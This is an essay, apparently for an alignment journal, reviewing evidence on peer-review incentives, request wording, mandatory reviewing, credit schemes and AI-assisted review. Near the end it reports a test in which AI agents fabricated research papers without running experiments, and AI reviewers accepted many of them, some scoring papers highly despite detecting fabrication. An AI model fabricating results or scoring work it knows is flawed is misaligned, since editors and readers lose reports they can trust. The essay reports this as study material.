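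A noisy rating is a bad basis for a large bonus. Suppose one review in five is excellent, and an editor correctly tells excellent reviews from ordinary ones 70% of the time. Out of 100 reviews, the editor would give the bonus to 14 of the 20 excellent ones and 24 of the 80 ordinary ones. Nearly two thirds of the bonuses would go to ordinary reviews. Six excellent reviewers would get nothing extra, and in a small field they would probably hear that others did. The Alignment Journal's plan to double the base fee for excellent work carries this risk, though an editor who has followed the whole discussion of a paper may well do better than 70%.

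Editors in the medical trial had a more detailed guide to scoring reviews out of 100. Most decent reviews were supposed to score between 71 and 80, and scores above 90 were for rare feats such as rerunning the analysis or catching something important that everyone else had missed. The median score was 75 both with and without payment. That is reassuring, but editors rated only 205 of the 333 reports, and they may have skipped the ones they found least interesting or most annoying.

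*Biology Open* used a much coarser scale in its pilot: 100 for a helpful review, 50 for one that needed improvement, and 0 for one so poor that the journal wouldn't pay. Every review scored 100. The reviews may all have been good, but according to the critique on PREreview, the editors knew which reviews belonged to the scheme, which could have made them more generous. The scale could still identify a disastrous review, but these scores can't show whether payment makes ordinary reviews better or worse.

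A small journal may only need to pay the same amount for every review that clearly engages with the paper. By refusing payment only in obvious cases, the editor can avoid most arguments about merit. If the journal also wants to reward exceptional work, it could pay extra for easily verified contributions, such as a counterexample that the authors accept or an error in a proof that a second reader confirms. Padding a review doesn't help to earn this bonus, which is available whether or not the paper is published.

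## Does the wording of a request change the feedback people give?

There is some evidence that changing a few words in a request improves the feedback people give, and it costs much less than paying for better reviews. In *Eliciting Advice Instead of Feedback Improves Developmental Input*, Blunden, Kristal and colleagues asked some people for "feedback" on another person's work and others for "advice". Their main field experiment, which had a preregistered analysis, produced 27,432 comments, and two laboratory studies involved another 806 people.

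In one study, people who were asked for advice wrote comments that were more specific and easier to act on. Independent raters in a follow-up study also judged this kind of comment more useful.

### Comments on a job letter

Harvard Business Review's *Why asking for advice is more effective than asking for feedback* describes an earlier, smaller study in which four of the same researchers found a similar difference. They showed 200 people an application letter for a tutoring job. One person who was asked for feedback concluded, "Overall, they seem like a reasonable applicant." Another, who was asked for advice, told the writer, "Describe your tutoring style and why you chose it," and suggested mentioning any experience with children and a goal for an average seven-year-old.

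The advice group suggested 34% more areas for improvement and 56% more ways to improve. If the feedback group had averaged two areas and three ways to improve, for example, the advice group would have averaged about 2.7 and 4.7. This gain is useful but smaller than a reader might expect from the two quoted comments.

The researchers found the same pattern when 194 employees commented on a colleague's recent work and when more than 70 executive education students evaluated their instructors.

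### Why might "advice" work better?

The researchers think people associate feedback with evaluation because they usually get it with school grades or a performance review. People giving feedback therefore judge what someone has already done, while people giving advice think about what that person could do next.

In the main study, people who gave advice focused more on the future, and the researchers' analysis linked this focus to their more concrete comments. This is fairly weak evidence that thinking about the future made the comments more concrete, because writing a suggestion and thinking about the future are almost the same activity.

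Another experiment with job letters tested the explanation more directly. The researchers told some people in the feedback group to focus on "developing the writer", and their comments were as critical and actionable as the advice group's, so the word "advice" is not essential. But the instruction also told people what the comments were for, so they may simply have learned that the writer wanted help and not a grade. An editor can state the purpose of a request without knowing which explanation is right.

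Journals usually ask for a "review" or a "report", and these experiments did not compare either word with "advice". The benefit of asking for advice instead could be larger for journals, because both words sound at least as much like evaluation as "feedback" does, or smaller, because experienced reviewers already know to list specific problems.

### Asking for specific examples

An editor could also keep the usual word and ask more specific questions. Burd, Bremner and colleagues tested this in *Gender bias and performance feedback* (2021) on 45,693 reviews of senior managers in a large British public sector organisation. They randomly gave about half the reviewers new versions of three questions.

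| Question | Old version asked for | New version asked for | Effect on specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths | Reasons, and up to three examples | Examples of how the manager relates to others and leads the team's work | Slightly lower |
| Areas to develop | Up to three examples | Concrete examples of what the manager could do | No clear change |
| Overall, as a role model | How the manager demonstrates this | Specific examples and, if needed, actions to improve | Higher |

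Answers became more specific only for the question that had not previously asked for examples. Burd and colleagues suggest that the phrase "up to three examples" had already made answers to the other two questions specific. Asking for examples therefore probably helps, but asking more emphatically doesn't seem to add much.

The new questions also looked like more work, and reviewers left the one about areas to develop blank 42.5% of the time, compared with 38.1% for the old version. Those who answered the new version wrote about four more words, where the average answer was 48 words. The two effects almost cancel out, so 100 reviews contained roughly 2,900 words of advice on development with either version.

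A journal reviewer who has agreed to write a report is unlikely to leave it blank. But a demanding form could make them hurry or decline the next paper.

### What does a concreteness score measure?

Yeomans reports in *A Concrete Example of Construct Construction in Natural Language* that, for some of the job-letter research, six online workers rated how specific and actionable each comment was. The two ratings correlated so strongly (0.92) that the researchers combined them into one score.

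Rating tens of thousands of comments this way would take a long time, so Burd and colleagues used Yeomans's program doc2concrete. It was trained on six collections of advice to find which words and short phrases tend to appear in concrete comments. It also uses two dictionaries that score words for concreteness, so "Friday" scores higher than "whenever".

Longer comments tend to get higher scores. Length correlated with human ratings of concreteness at 0.54 across the collections of advice that Yeomans analysed, and at 0.76 in comments on colleagues at a food company. Longer comments often contain more detail, but Goldberg and colleagues' experiment at NeurIPS showed that raters also reward padding. Some of the apparent gain from a new wording could therefore come from people writing more.

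Neither the program nor an online worker can check whether a technical comment is correct. The comment "Lemma 3 fails when there are only two agents" is very concrete even if it is wrong.

### Better suggestions and a weaker verdict

Most people in these studies were employees, students or online workers commenting on things they could easily understand. A reviewer of alignment research also has to decide whether the paper's claims are true, and a request for advice might distract the reviewer from that.

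Suppose the main theorem in a paper is false because the author overlooked a special case. A reviewer trying to help suggests a worked example, simpler notation and a comparison with earlier research. Most raters would probably call these suggestions useful because they are concrete and focused on the future, but the author could spend a week following them without fixing the theorem.

Asking how to improve a paper implies that it is worth improving, which may discourage a reviewer from saying that its central idea doesn't work. Suggesting improvements also leaves less time for checking the paper. In Schroter and colleagues' study, BMJ reviewers found fewer than a third of the planted errors even when assessing a paper was their whole task.

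On the other hand, people in the advice group were more critical of the job letter. A request for advice might therefore encourage a polite reviewer to mention an error they would otherwise have left out. Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by planting errors in a paper, as Schroter and colleagues did, and asking a random half of the reviewers for advice and the other half for an assessment. They would need to count both the errors each group found and the suggestions it made.

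The vague comment about the "reasonable applicant" does at least contain a verdict, which editors need as well as suggestions. The safest approach is to ask for the two separately. It also makes sense to ask whether the main claim is correct before asking how to improve the paper. Distill's editors found it hard to judge articles fairly after spending weeks helping the authors, and a reviewer who has just written two pages of suggestions may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

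### Do rubrics help?

A rubric is a form with a separate score or comment for each aspect of the work, such as soundness, originality and clarity. It can stop reviewers from forgetting something important, but the separate scores may add little information beyond an overall score. In Burd and colleagues' trial, reviewers rated managers from 1 to 5 on a list of leadership qualities, and most of the variation in these ratings came from whether a manager was rated well or badly overall.

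People let an overall impression affect every score they give, though good managers may also really be good at most things. A reviewer who likes a paper could easily let that affect every score too.

Small changes to a rubric can also change the scores. One item asked whether managers were "visible and approachable at all times". When the researchers changed this to "accessible and approachable", managers got higher ratings, and the item matched their other ratings more closely. Burd and colleagues take this as a sign that accessibility is more relevant to good performance than visibility. The scores may also have changed because the new version dropped "at all times", which is a hard standard to meet. And an item that agrees more closely with the others adds less new information.

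An alignment journal could instead ask questions that are hard to answer from a general impression, such as "Which proofs did you check line by line?" or "Which assumption is least likely to hold for a real AI system?" The answers would also show the editor which parts of the paper nobody has checked. Reviewers may not volunteer what they checked. *The Signals We Give* reports that people withhold a surprising amount of positive feedback as well as negative. If a reviewer verifies a lemma but doesn't mention it, the editor can't tell whether they checked it or skipped it.

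### Making criticism welcome

People often keep quiet about a problem that someone else would like to fix. In *"Just Letting You Know..." Underestimating Others' Desire for Constructive Feedback*, Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues (2022) first found that only 2.6% of people told a survey administrator about food or lipstick on the administrator's face. In five experiments with 1,984 people, they then found that people underestimate how much others want constructive criticism, mainly because they don't realise how valuable it would be. Asking people to imagine the other person's point of view reduced this mistake. In a public speaking contest, speakers improved less when they received less constructive feedback.

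Telling reviewers that criticism is welcome might correct the same mistake, but this is an inference, since the experiments corrected it by changing the critic's perspective. The invitation may also be less effective in peer review, where reviewers already know their job is to find problems. All of these experiments involved problems the person receiving the feedback could fix, and a reviewer may hesitate much more to tell a friend that a year of work rests on a false assumption.

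Friendship could make reviewers less direct, however the request is worded. In a study Blunden (2018) presented as a poster, employees gave more comments, and more concrete ones, to colleagues they felt less close to. In a related experiment, people who felt more distant worried less about damaging the relationship. This is a problem for a speciality where everyone knows each other, and another reason to include a reviewer from a neighbouring field.

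Asking for advice may even make the problem slightly worse. Liu and Gal (2011), in *Bringing Us Together or Driving Us Apart*, found that when an organisation asks consumers for advice, they feel closer to it and are more willing to deal with it. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, asking for advice does this better than asking for opinions or expectations. A journal might therefore win a reviewer's loyalty by asking for advice, but if the reviewer also feels closer to the author, they may soften their criticism. Liu and Gal studied customers and donors, so both effects are speculative for reviewers. An editor could limit the risk by making the request personally, so that the reviewer feels closer to the journal than to the author.

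The Harvard Business Review article warns that novices often find critical, specific comments discouraging, and suggests they ask for feedback instead. That may be reasonable for a student's first draft, but it is bad advice for a student about to publish a false theorem, who needs to hear about the error, however gently the reviewer explains it.

Authors may also take in only part of a long report. In *An exploratory field study of students' memory for written feedback comments* (2024), 279 students recalled an average of 25% of the comments on a practice exam a few days later, and they remembered criticism better than praise. In six other experiments, readers remembered evaluations of past work better than suggestions for the future, the opposite of what the psychologists who ran them expected. Memory matters less here than in a classroom because an author can reread a report. Still, a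 reviewer with 20 comments should say which two or three matter most.

### Letting authors choose the kind of criticism

When Adam Shimi and colleagues asked for Alignment Forum posts to review in 2021, one commenter suggested letting authors request a "come at me bro" review. The commenter thought that exploratory posts need readers who tolerate gaps and half-formed ideas, but that an author who is confident in a result should be able to invite people to refute it. Readers could then put more trust in posts that survived. The commenter offered several of their own posts and said that checking the proofs was not enough, since reviewers could also object that a post had the wrong framing or that its claims were true but useless.

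Other authors in the same discussion had different requests. One had written a post explaining why quantum computing was not a promising route to alignment, and wanted to know why readers kept asking what made it promising. Another wanted people to engage with a general method and not just the examples. A third had argued that a widely cited result was wrong and wanted an independent opinion. Each request needs a different reviewer. Someone who has never studied quantum computing might be best placed to explain why a post about it is confusing, but couldn't settle a dispute over a technical result.

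Which feedback is useful also depends on the stage of the work. If an idea is still too vague to be true or false, trying to refute it is mostly a waste of time, and the author needs help making it precise. With a theorem, it is better to find a fatal error before anyone spends time improving the introduction.

However, authors shouldn't have complete control over what reviewers are asked. Someone with a shaky proof could ask for comments on the writing and later tell people that experts had reviewed the paper. A journal should always check the main claim and let authors choose what else reviewers comment on. An open invitation to refute a post is also little evidence that the post is right if nobody qualified accepts it, so readers need to know who tried and which parts they examined.

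One person in the discussion worried that public reviews would upset authors and discourage them from writing. Shimi's team agreed that it should at least tell authors before publishing a review. A request for refutation largely avoids this problem because the author has asked for criticism.

### Two requests for the same draft

Imagine a draft which argues that an AI agent will let people switch it off as long as it is unsure what they want. Theorem 1 covers a single decision, and Theorem 2 extends the result to a long series of decisions. The author could ask one reader to help improve it:

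> I'd like your advice on the next version of this draft. What would you change, and how? Please give specific examples where you can. Two colleagues got lost in Section 3, so I'd especially like to know where you had to reread. I'd much rather rewrite a section now than confuse people later. Someone else is checking the proofs, so you don't need to.

| Phrase | Evidence |
|---|---|
| "your advice on the next version" | Good evidence from Blunden and colleagues, but not with expert reviewers |
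| "What would you change, and how?" | Mixed. A similar question in Burd and colleagues' trial did not make answers more specific, and more people left it blank |
| "specific examples" | Some support from the same trial, where answers improved on the question that had not asked for examples before |
| "Two colleagues got lost in Section 3" | Untested |
| "I'd much rather rewrite a section now" | An inference from Abi-Esber and colleagues |
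| "Someone else is checking the proofs" | Untested |

A request to find errors would look quite different:

> Please try to show that Theorem 2 is false. I'm least sure of Lemma 4, which assumes that the agent can't influence what people tell it. A counterexample or a missing assumption would help, and so would an argument that the whole approach is mistaken. You don't need to suggest a fix. Please list the steps you checked, including any that seem correct. I want to know about a serious error even if it means abandoning the paper.

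| Phrase | Evidence |
|---|---|
| "try to show that Theorem 2 is false" | Untested, but close to the Alignment Forum suggestion |
| "The step I trust least is Lemma 4" | Untested. It could save time or distract from an error elsewhere |
| "the whole approach is mistaken" | Untested. The forum commenter invited objections of this kind |
| "You don't need to suggest a fix" | Untested |
| "including any that seem correct" | An inference from *The Signals We Give* |
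| "even if I have to abandon the paper" | A weaker inference from Abi-Esber and colleagues, who studied only problems that people could fix |

There is better evidence for asking reviewers how to improve a paper than for asking them to find errors, but finding errors matters more when the paper's value depends on a proof. An editor with only one suitable reviewer could ask them to look for errors first and request advice only if the proof holds up, so that the reviewer doesn't waste an afternoon improving the explanation of a false result.

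## Can review duties, credits or AI tools make up for too few volunteers?

People can decline even a carefully worded request to review. Large machine-learning conferences no longer rely on requests alone and require authors to review other people's papers. Other proposals would let people earn the right to submit papers by reviewing, send reviewers fewer papers, or give part of the work to AI.

### Making authors review

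For its 2027 conference, ICLR requires every submission to have at least one author who will review three or more papers. Anyone with three or more submissions must review at least six. To qualify, a reviewer must have had a paper accepted at a listed machine-learning venue. Teams with no qualified member don't have to review, but each author can submit only one such paper. Nobody may be an author on more than 20 submissions, and ICLR rejects any excess at random.

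NeurIPS and ICML, another very large machine-learning conference, have similar rules. ACL Rolling Review's *Incentives 2026*, which covers several computational linguistics conferences, sets the broadest review duty.

| Venue | Who has to review | What can happen if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | One qualified author per paper, and anyone with three or more papers | ICLR rejects their papers |
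| ICML 2026 | One qualified author per paper, and anyone with four or more papers | ICML rejects all their papers |
| NeurIPS 2026 | One author per paper (2025 rule) | They can't see reviews of their own papers until they finish or the response period is nearly over. In the worst cases, NeurIPS rejects their papers |
| ACL Rolling Review 2026 | All authors | They can't see reviews of their own papers, and may have to skip the next round of submissions |

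A duty like this makes the supply of reviews grow with the number of papers. If every paper needs three reviews and brings a different author who writes three, there are enough reviews. But a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions provided no reviewer. If each of the others supplied three reviews, there would be only 2.4 per paper. An author with 20 submissions owes only six reviews, while those papers need about 60. Co-authors and invited reviewers have to write the rest.

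ICLR's program chairs say that papers without a qualified author were about half as likely to be accepted after full review, although many were excellent. They admit that the one-paper limit may hurt established researchers from other disciplines and may tempt qualified people to put their names on papers they didn't work on.

There is very little evidence on how compulsory reviewing affects review quality. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) calls the conference's 2025 penalties a successful pilot and extends them to area chairs, but gives no figures. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (Zhong, 2026) calls a universal duty a "slow-acting poison", arguing that people who can't refuse will do the minimum, but it gives no data either.

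ICLR's public scores are mildly reassuring. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) found that reviewers of the same paper disagreed slightly less in 2025 than in 2023. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compulsory reviewing, and reviewers can also agree because they carelessly give every paper a middling score.

Penalties mostly catch blatant cases. Zhong reports that CVPR, a computer vision conference, rejected 19 otherwise acceptable papers in 2025 as a penalty for highly irresponsible reviewing. ICML rejected about 500 submissions in 2026 after catching reviewers who had broken a ban on AI, according to *AI's latest casualty* (2026). Less obvious failings, such as asking every author for "more experiments", are much harder to punish.

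A duty to review would help an alignment journal less than it helps ICLR, because it wouldn't apply to economists and philosophers who never submit alignment papers. A new journal still trying to attract papers also can't demand much of its authors.

### Earning the right to submit

Zhong would replace some of these duties with "OpenReview Points", named after the website that many machine-learning conferences use to manage reviews. A standard review might earn one point, an emergency review two, and recognition as an outstanding reviewer another three. People could spend five points to skip a review duty, 10 to excuse a co-author, 50 to get an extra expert reviewer for a disputed paper, or 100 on free conference registration. Authors might also have to deposit 10 points with each submission, which they would lose if the paper was clearly not ready.

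Zhong offers these numbers only as examples, and they would need a lot of adjustment. Someone writing six standard reviews a year would need almost 17 years to earn a free registration, while the person who wrote the extra expert review would earn 50 points at once.

Newcomers would start with some points and get refunds on their first few submissions. Experts who rarely submit could save points for a later paper or for registration, but couldn't sell them or give them away. This restriction is sensible because rich laboratories could otherwise buy their way out of reviewing, but it makes points nearly worthless to a mathematician who will never submit to these conferences.

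*Paying for Publication with Peer Review* (Ozer, 2026) describes a simpler system at a working journal. *Quorum*, an information technology journal that Ozer founded and edits, opened in September 2026. A person earns one credit for their first review of a paper and nothing more for reviewing a revised version. Submitting a paper uses one credit. Since nobody had any credits at the start, the editors can invite up to 20 papers without using credits. Other newcomers have to review before they submit, and the journal's software matches them to papers by keywords, reputation and workload. Reviewers don't need earlier publications, which is welcoming but could leave a beginner judging a difficult paper.

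Ozer simulated the journal's first two years. In a community that grew to about 60 people, 48.8% of papers still lacked three reviewers after 60 days if the software invited only close matches. That share fell to 4.6% when the software widened its search after a week and let people in related areas volunteer. The result supports open lists of papers like the Alignment Journal's, though it depends on Ozer's guess about how often people would volunteer.

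However, the simulation can't show that credits attract reviewers, because it gives each person a fixed chance of accepting an invitation, 40% on average, regardless of how many credits they have. It also leaves out conflicts of interest, which are a serious problem in a small field.

Credits also pile up, because each paper creates three and uses one. In the small community, the average member ended with 5.3 unused credits, enough to submit five papers without reviewing again. The incentive to review would therefore be weakest where reviewers are hardest to find. Ozer suggests that the journal could cap each person's balance or let credits expire, but neither would give someone who rarely submits a reason to earn credits.

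### Reviewing fewer papers

Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026), in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, model a lottery that authors can choose to enter. It randomly rejects a small share of its entries before anyone reviews them. They present this as a thought experiment, not a policy.

Each paper has a true quality, but the editor sees only a noisy estimate of it. When reviewers have more papers, they spend less time on each, and editors have to use less qualified people. Noise therefore grows with load:

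noise = usual noise × (share of papers reviewed)^β

Here β measures how strongly noise responds to load. If everyone enters a lottery that removes 10% of papers, noise falls by 10% when β is 1 and by 57% when β is 8. The venue still accepts the same number of papers, so the lottery changes only which ones get in.

Weaker papers enter because their authors have little to lose. If the lottery rejects 10% of entries, entering lowers the chance of acceptance by nine percentage points for a paper that had a 90% chance, but by only 0.2 points for one that had a 2% chance. Both authors benefit from more accurate reviewing if they care about the quality of what they read. Authors whose papers fall below some level of quality therefore volunteer, and the others don't. This suits the venue too, because it mostly loses papers it would have rejected anyway.

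The main results use a β of 8, which is probably far too high. In a simulation of 100 authors who cared equally about publishing and about the quality of the literature, roughly the weakest 46% entered a lottery that rejected 5% of entries. The lottery therefore removed only about 2.3% of all papers, yet a β of 8 implies that this reduces noise by 17%.

Tang and colleagues estimate β at about 0.06 from ICLR's reviews between 2017 and 2025. At that value, removing 10% of papers reduces noise by less than 1%. With ICLR's level of noise, a lottery that everyone enters would improve a venue that accepts 10% of papers only if β were about 1 or higher, and a venue that accepts 20% only if β were more than 20.

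They consider 0.06 a lower bound, since ICLR was also increasing the number of reviews per paper. But Arbuzov and colleagues' results give another reason for doubt. Between 2023 and 2025, ICLR's scores became less useful for telling papers apart because more papers got similar, middling scores, not because busy reviewers disagreed more.

The model also assumes that authors know how good their papers are and care about more than their own success. If they give 90% of the weight to publishing, the voluntary lottery achieves almost none of its possible benefit. The simulated gain was nearly three times as large with 20 authors as with 500, because each author in a small community has more influence on the load. But the editor of a small journal can read the submissions and reject the weakest, which seems better than drawing lots.

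Another option is to spend less time on most papers. Arbuzov and colleagues describe a system in which software first checks each paper for basic problems. Authors then rank short summaries of each other's work, 20 people give a quick judgement of each paper, and only the leading papers get full reviews. The team estimates this would take 87 working years of expert time for ICLR 2027, compared with 188 for the first round of ordinary reviews. A speciality with 15 experts couldn't supply the 20 readers each paper needs.

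### Papers are getting easier to write than to check

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). At ICLR, papers under review more than doubled in a year, from 18,791 to 40,458. AI writing tools may well have contributed, but these counts can't show how much, because machine learning was already growing quickly before the tools were much use.

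Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that AI had written more than half the text of 9% of ICLR's 2026 papers. Such papers may do badly in review. *AI in Peer Review*, by Dase, Colin-Arce and colleagues, describes a study at the journal *Organization Science*, where submissions had risen by 42%. The journal invited only 3.2% of authors to revise and resubmit when a detector attributed over 70% of their manuscript to AI. The editors made their decisions separately from the detection, so prejudice against AI probably doesn't fully explain the low rate.

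Even simple checks take people's time. In 2026, ICLR used software to look for references to papers that don't exist, but it raised so many false alarms that at least three people had to examine each flagged submission.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, argue that producing a paper is coming to take less work than finding out whether it contributes reliable knowledge. Their model describes a possible cycle in which overloaded reviewers judge papers by superficial signs of quality, which rewards authors for producing those signs with little effort and so adds to the load. The model uses illustrative numbers, so it doesn't show that any conference is in this cycle. But faster coding and experiments will also increase the amount of good work to check, and curl's maintainers found that good reports can be as exhausting as bad ones.

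### AI comments on human reviews

An AI system can help a reviewer without judging the paper. The Alignment Journal's post about its plans for AI describes a 2025 experiment at ICLR in which a program read more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews before authors saw them. It sent the reviewers private, optional suggestions about vague comments, points the paper had already addressed, and unprofessional language.

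About 27% of reviewers who got AI suggestions revised their reviews. Evaluators who didn't know which version was revised preferred the revision 89% of the time, and reviewers who got suggestions also wrote longer and more substantial replies to authors. This is good evidence that AI can make reviews clearer and more specific. It doesn't show that the reviewers found more errors, and the revised reviews were longer, which tends to impress people regardless of quality. The system also gave reviewers slightly more work, so it wouldn't help an editor who can't find a reviewer.

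A randomised experiment at ICML in 2026 barred some reviewers from using AI and let others use it to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to assess the work. Kim and colleagues found almost no difference in scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence. Reviews under the looser rule were 5.5% to 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher.

This tested the effect of the rules rather than the effect of AI, because many reviewers broke them. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted using it in ways the rule forbade. They often blamed their workload or uncertainty about what the rules allowed. Reviewers who used AI said it saved time, but the survey can't show how much.

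### What AI reviewers catch and miss

The largest trial of complete AI reviews took place at AAAI-26, a general AI conference. Each of 22,977 papers got one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation, for less than $1 per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the biggest advantage in finding technical errors. They rated the AI reviews worse than human ones for dwelling on minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions.

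Among reviewers, 46.6% thought the AI had caught problems that people would struggle to find, and 49.4% thought it had missed things people would catch. Only 13.8% changed their evaluation because of it. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. These are all opinions. Authors were the most enthusiastic, but they may just have liked getting more suggestions.

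AI reviewers can also be easy to fool. Liu and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents wrote fabricated papers without running any experiments, and some AI reviewing systems accepted up to 82% of them. Some systems detected signs of fabrication and still gave a high score. In other work, rewriting a paper's prose without changing its content altered its AI scores. An editor should therefore use AI to find specific problems that a person can check, and ignore its overall verdict.

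The Alignment Journal plans roughly this. AI would flag errors that an editor can confirm before sending a paper to reviewers. After submitting their own reports, reviewers would also see one from a specialised AI service, which costs about $30 per paper. The delay should stop them from building their assessment around the AI's list of problems, though they may waste some time finding errors the AI had already caught.

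The delay protects only partly, because reviewers may use their own chatbots first. The journal plans to allow this but require disclosure. If two reviewers ask similar systems about a paper, their reports may agree without being independent, which is another reason to ask what each reviewer checked.

Some of the evidence on AI's weaknesses is already dated. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which people favoured the more novel ones and GPT-4o, now an old model, did not. In The Unjournal's early comparison of 33 to 45 pairs of evaluations, the best models' overall ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as humans agreed with each other. That is a low standard because reviewers often disagree, but it makes it hard to claim that only people can give a sensible overall rating.

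On current evidence, experts are hardest to replace on questions that can't be answered from the manuscript, such as whether the authors did what they describe. In a test that Liu and colleagues discuss, an auditor spotted hidden flaws in AI-generated research with 53.7% accuracy from the paper alone and 81.5% when it could also see records of the work. Journals can ask authors for code and logs, which would also help human reviewers.

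Judging whether a result matters for alignment is harder still. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof that an agent will let people switch it off, but someone still has to decide whether the theorem defines this in a way that matches what people care about, and whether a real AI system would satisfy its assumptions. AI can suggest objections, but there is often no agreed answer to test the AI against. A small field could therefore use AI to check algebra, code and references, and save its few experts for these questions.
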